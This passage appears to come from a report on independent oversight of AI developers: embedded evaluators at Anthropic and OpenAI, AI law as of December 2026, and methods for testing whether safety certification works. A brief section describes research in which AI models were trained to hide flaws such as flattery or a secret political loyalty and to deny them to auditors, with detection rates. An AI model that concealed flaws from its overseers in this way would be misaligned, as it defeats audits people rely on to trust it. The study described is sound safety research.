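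OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated that the report noted any missing information that was important to their conclusions. These terms were better than those in June, when, as METR (2026) disclosed, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve an entire evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

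METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they also depended on OpenAI in another way. They worried that a harsh report might stop companies inviting outsiders after the next incident, and wrote that this had affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the online post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that such a report "would not have been called independent in any other industry", and wanted powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

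The objection to the terms OpenAI set is fair, but outsiders learned far more from the report than they would have from the company's account alone.

### Promises to embed assessors

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers then signed a letter saying that independent evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

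On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which combines several of the positions in the table above. Each company is to have its own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own.

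Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Size and length | What the assessors see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Findings without a veto; METR may publicly criticise redactions |
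| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Records of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Not announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models used only internally |
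| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted considerable control over publication, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. But only METR has this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. Six people are also very few, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

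OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Assessors have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone other than approved staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

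Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is valuable because readers would at least know there was a gap.

Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that a model misbehaves without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had objected to it. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, comes closest, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

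### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union goes furthest, as its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models and to give the evaluators adequate access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a company that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The companies choose the evaluators, and an evaluator's refusal does not block a release.

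Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, demand access to them, impose fines and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw a model. The Commission comes closest to being a public regulator that can issue a binding refusal, although it would normally do so after the release.

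California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It does not require an outside audit. An earlier California bill would have required independent audits every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the worst risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which would cover the head of safety at the invented company.

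New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53, but it creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than the 15 days California generally allows.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

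| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards that every developer must meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act would turn a public regulator into a certifier. The SAFE AI Act would try to combine a regulator's independence with an employee's access, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any of the three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. The department would then have some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

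OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements and will support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Objections to outside reviewers

Auditors tend to please clients they depend on. Pollution auditors in Gujarat did so until someone other than the client chose and paid them. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it would probably fail the researchers' test that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic says funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would help most if its managers also assigned the evaluators.

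METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In a field this small, most people who understand the models have worked with or for the companies that make them. A rule against such ties would exclude most of the competent reviewers, so disclosure is more realistic.

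Regulators can be captured or overruled too. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sided with Boeing against their own specialists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost a commissioner in 2025. Working inside the company carries a particular risk of capture. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

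The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power station, and it moves them to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators could rotate faster, perhaps every year or two, though each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company works. Evaluators should also report to someone outside the company who has the authority to act on their findings.

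The complaint that outsiders see too little is the hardest to answer, because a company can grant a reviewer a long list of access rights and still leave out the one document that matters. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, so free conversation with staff is at least as important as access to the models. Such conversation is easy to discourage, and OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher over communications with METR may already have discouraged it. Before an outside reviewer arrives, a company should write down what its employees may tell the reviewer and forbid managers to punish anyone for saying it.

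## Testing whether the review works in practice

A director, auditor or outside evaluator judging an existing review will probably look first at how often it refuses submissions, because that figure is easy to get. To interpret it, they also need to know how many submissions deserved refusal and what happened to them before the formal decision. Without that information, they can't tell whether a certifier who has never refused anything is a rubber stamp.

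### What a run of approvals shows

Suppose one submission in ten deserves refusal and a sound reviewer catches every one. That reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of approving any given submission, and about a 12 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of approving twenty in a row. A rubber stamp approves everything, so a run of twenty approvals is about eight times as likely with a rubber stamp as with a sound reviewer. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 89 per cent sure, after seeing that run, that the reviewer is a rubber stamp.

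All this depends on the guess that one submission in ten deserves refusal. If only one in fifty does, a sound reviewer would pass twenty in a row 67 per cent of the time, so the run shows very little. An unbroken record of approvals can therefore come from careful engineers or from a useless review. Asking outsiders to re-examine a sample of old files is the best way to replace the guess with an estimate.

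The count can also start too late. If the certifier warns engineers that a model will fail and they repair it before the decision, the record shows only an approval.

### The surveillance court's two sets of figures

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which came to authorise much of President Bush's surveillance programme, normally hears only from the government. In 1996 it approved all 839 applications for surveillance or searches without changing any of them, according to the Department of Justice (1997). The Department of Justice (2026) reports two official counts for 2025.

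| | Justice Department's count | Courts' count |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Proposed applications for surveillance or searches |
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as proposed | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | Not reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

By the first count the court changed 3 per cent of applications. By the second it changed or refused 39 per cent.

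The gap comes from the court's procedure. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, described that procedure in letters to Congress (Walton 2013). The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. Once the government knows which way the judge is leaning, it can add facts, accept narrower terms, ask for a hearing or give up. Most applications that would have failed never reach the final count. Over three months in 2013, Walton found substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters, though he warned that deciding whether the court had caused a change "can be a judgment call".

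The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the fuller count, treats a proposal as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge would not grant it. That is a good rule for a company to copy. The office does not count cases in which the government only added facts to win approval, but a company should, because reviewers often do the most good in those cases.

Even the fuller count shows only that the judges challenged what they read. They rely on the government for the facts, and the FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. The Justice Department's inspector general reported on 29 applications that the court had approved (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). Four of the files were missing, and the other 25 all had gaps or contradictions,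 with an average of about 20 per application.

The department later told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The department considered only four material, so most were probably harmless. But FBI supervisors had signed to confirm they had checked the files, and the auditors generally found no evidence of a thorough check. Anyone judging a review should trace a few approved files back to the raw evidence, because a reviewer can ask hard questions about a false statement without discovering that it is false.

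### Planted cases

A more direct test is to submit a file with a known defect and see whether the reviewer finds it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this to three of the institutional review boards that approve research on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a plan to pour a litre of a made-up product into a woman's abdomen to help her heal after surgery.

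Two boards raised objections that the investigators could not answer, and a member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, a company called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast never checked the claim that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, although a search of the agency's online database would have found no such clearance.

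Coast's approval record also suggested that its review was weak. A congressman told the hearing in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012) that Coast's records showed 356 approvals out of 356 proposals over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Even if only one proposal in a hundred deserved refusal, a sound board would approve 356 in a row about 3 per cent of the time. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the figures and asked why the GAO had tested three boards instead of 40 or 50.

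The GAO had picked boards with light paperwork, so one failure in three is weak evidence about review boards in general. But this is a poor defence of Coast, because missing one glaring defect is enough to show that a review was bad. Applied Clinical Trials reported that Coast soon decided to close and move its trials to other boards.

Showing that a review is good takes many more cases. A reviewer who misses one defect in ten would still catch all thirty defects in a test of thirty planted files about 4 per cent of the time. A perfect score on that test therefore rules out a miss rate much above 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but does not rule out lower rates. At the same confidence, a perfect score on ten files is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes a perfect score on about 300 files.

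The calculation also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 AI models a hidden flaw, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An automated auditor allowed ten guesses found the flaw in about 36 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the flaw from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. A company could therefore raise its reviewers' score considerably by planting defects that are easier to find.

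The score also depends on what reviewers are allowed to see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which several teams found an objective planted in a model, but the team without access to the training data failed to find it.

Internal auditors, or somebody else outside the certifier's office, could run the test like this:

1. Copy real files from past releases and change one thing in each. They might delete a failed test, swap in results from an older version, or describe a major update as minor.
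2. Write down each defect and the rule it breaks, and give the list to the board committee before the test starts.
3. Mix the files with genuine submissions over several months. Include some sound files as well, because a reviewer who refuses everything would also catch thirty out of thirty.
4. Count a catch only if the reviewer identifies the defect.
5. Make sure that the release software cannot launch anything on the strength of a planted file.

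Planting a defective file in the review can show that certifiers are able to find a defect. It can't show that they would refuse a launch the chief executive cares about, because nobody powerful wants the planted file to pass.

### Warning signs in the records

Evidence about pressure on certifiers has to come from dates, logs and people. Each sign of pressure has an innocent explanation, so anyone judging the review should look for launches that show several.

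- **Time between evidence and signature.** A certifier who signs an hour after receiving a 200-page report has probably not read it, unless they followed the tests as they ran. The chair of Coast's board voted for the GAO's study without reading the full plan.
- **Decisions dated after launch.** The cause may be a clerical slip, or somebody may have launched first and asked later. Reasons that appear afterwards are a similar sign: an outside expert wrote a report supporting Coast's decision five months after the approval, on the day before the hearing.
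- **The override log.** An empty log could mean that leaders accept every refusal, that they press certifiers before a refusal reaches paper, or that nobody keeps the log.
- **Exemptions claimed.** The judge should list every launch that skipped review and check whether the rules allowed it. A jump in exemptions just after a refusal is more worrying than a steady number.
- **Turnover among certifiers.** Departures matter most when they follow disputes, so the judge needs the dates of both.
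- **Confidential surveys.** Boeing's survey of its representatives revealed undue pressure that no certificate mentioned. But Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves, and in a team of five an anonymous answer is easy to trace. Interviews by an outsider work better in a team that small.

### How managers can game the tests

Managers who know which figures the board watches can improve the figures without improving the review. The FBI's own accuracy checks had a mild form of this problem. Field offices learned in advance which application the checkers would examine and had time to gather documents for it. Horowitz reasoned that checks done this way should find fewer unsupported facts than checks of the original file. The checkers still found about 390 problems, in 39 of the 42 applications whose results he reviewed.

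Homewood and colleagues cite research which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, so some warning is useful. The sensible compromise is to announce that checks will happen but not which files they will cover.

| Measure | How managers can game it | How to limit that |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Submit hopeless proposals for the certifier to refuse | Count only refusals of plans that leaders wanted |
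| Changes before approval | Put easy faults in the first draft | Ask engineers what each change cost in time or features |
| Planted cases | Warn the certifiers, or plant obvious defects | Have outsiders build the files and vary the defects |
| Time to signature | Leave a finished certificate in a drawer for a week | Check when the certifier opened the file and what they asked |
| Dates | Backdate the certificate | Take both times from the release software |
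| Override log | Settle disagreements by telephone | Ask certifiers privately, every quarter, about refusals they considered and dropped |
| Exemptions | Split a major change into minor ones | Compare each version with the last one certified |
| Turnover | Promote an awkward certifier out of the post | Interview everyone who leaves the role, including those who stay at the company |
| Survey | Hint that bad results will hurt the team | Let the board committee commission it, and watch the response rate |

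None of these remedies works if the managers being examined also collect the data. The board should avoid tying anyone's bonus to one of the measures, since that would pay people to manipulate it.

### One company put through every test

Another hypothetical company has certified its AI models for two years. It makes many small products and one flagship, which earns most of its revenue. The board asks an outsider to judge the review, and she finds the following.

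| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals | None in 40 formal submissions, four of them for the flagship |
| Earlier drafts | 46 in all; teams withdrew six after the certifiers' comments and made substantive changes to eight more |
| Planted cases | Certifiers caught 28 of 30 defective files and approved nine of ten sound ones |
| Time to signature | Typically eight working days, but under four hours for each flagship launch |
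| Dates | One flagship certificate came two days after the launch |
| Override log | Empty |
| Exemptions | Twelve "minor updates", of which three were major under the company's rules, all for the flagship |
| Turnover | Two heads of certification left, each within a month of a flagship launch |
| Survey | 16 of 20 staff replied; seven reported pressure, and six of those named the flagship |

The certifiers passed 40 submissions in a row. If one in ten deserved refusal, a sound reviewer would do that only 1.5 per cent of the time. But the certifiers' comments stopped or changed 14 of the 46 drafts, or 30 per cent, so the missing refusals do not show that the review is failing. She reads the 14 files and confirms that the changes dealt with safety and came after the comments.

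The planted cases clearly show that the certifiers are competent, but nearly half of those who replied to the survey reported pressure. Both findings can be true because no executive was waiting for the planted files to pass, so those cases did not test the certifiers under pressure.

The fast signatures may be innocent, because the certifiers may have followed the flagship models for months and had little left to read. Their notes for two of the four launches support this, with long lists of questions and requests for tests. For the other two she finds no notes from before the day of signature, and one of those is the launch with the late certificate. The departures are harder to interpret. One former head took a better-paid job elsewhere, and the other declines to talk.

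She concludes that the review works for ordinary products. With two misses in thirty, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. At that rate, if one ordinary proposal in ten is defective, about 2 per cent of approvals would be wrong, which is tolerable for products that can do little harm.

She advises the board not to rely on a certificate for the flagship unless notes show that somebody did the work. The empty override log doesn't reassure her, because leaders had no need to overrule certifiers who signed within four hours. She cannot prove that anyone pressured the certifiers, and they may have trusted the flagship's engineers too much, but either way nobody checked those two launches properly. She asks the board to have outsiders retest both models and the three changes that wrongly skipped review, starting with the model that was on sale for two days before anyone certified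 it.
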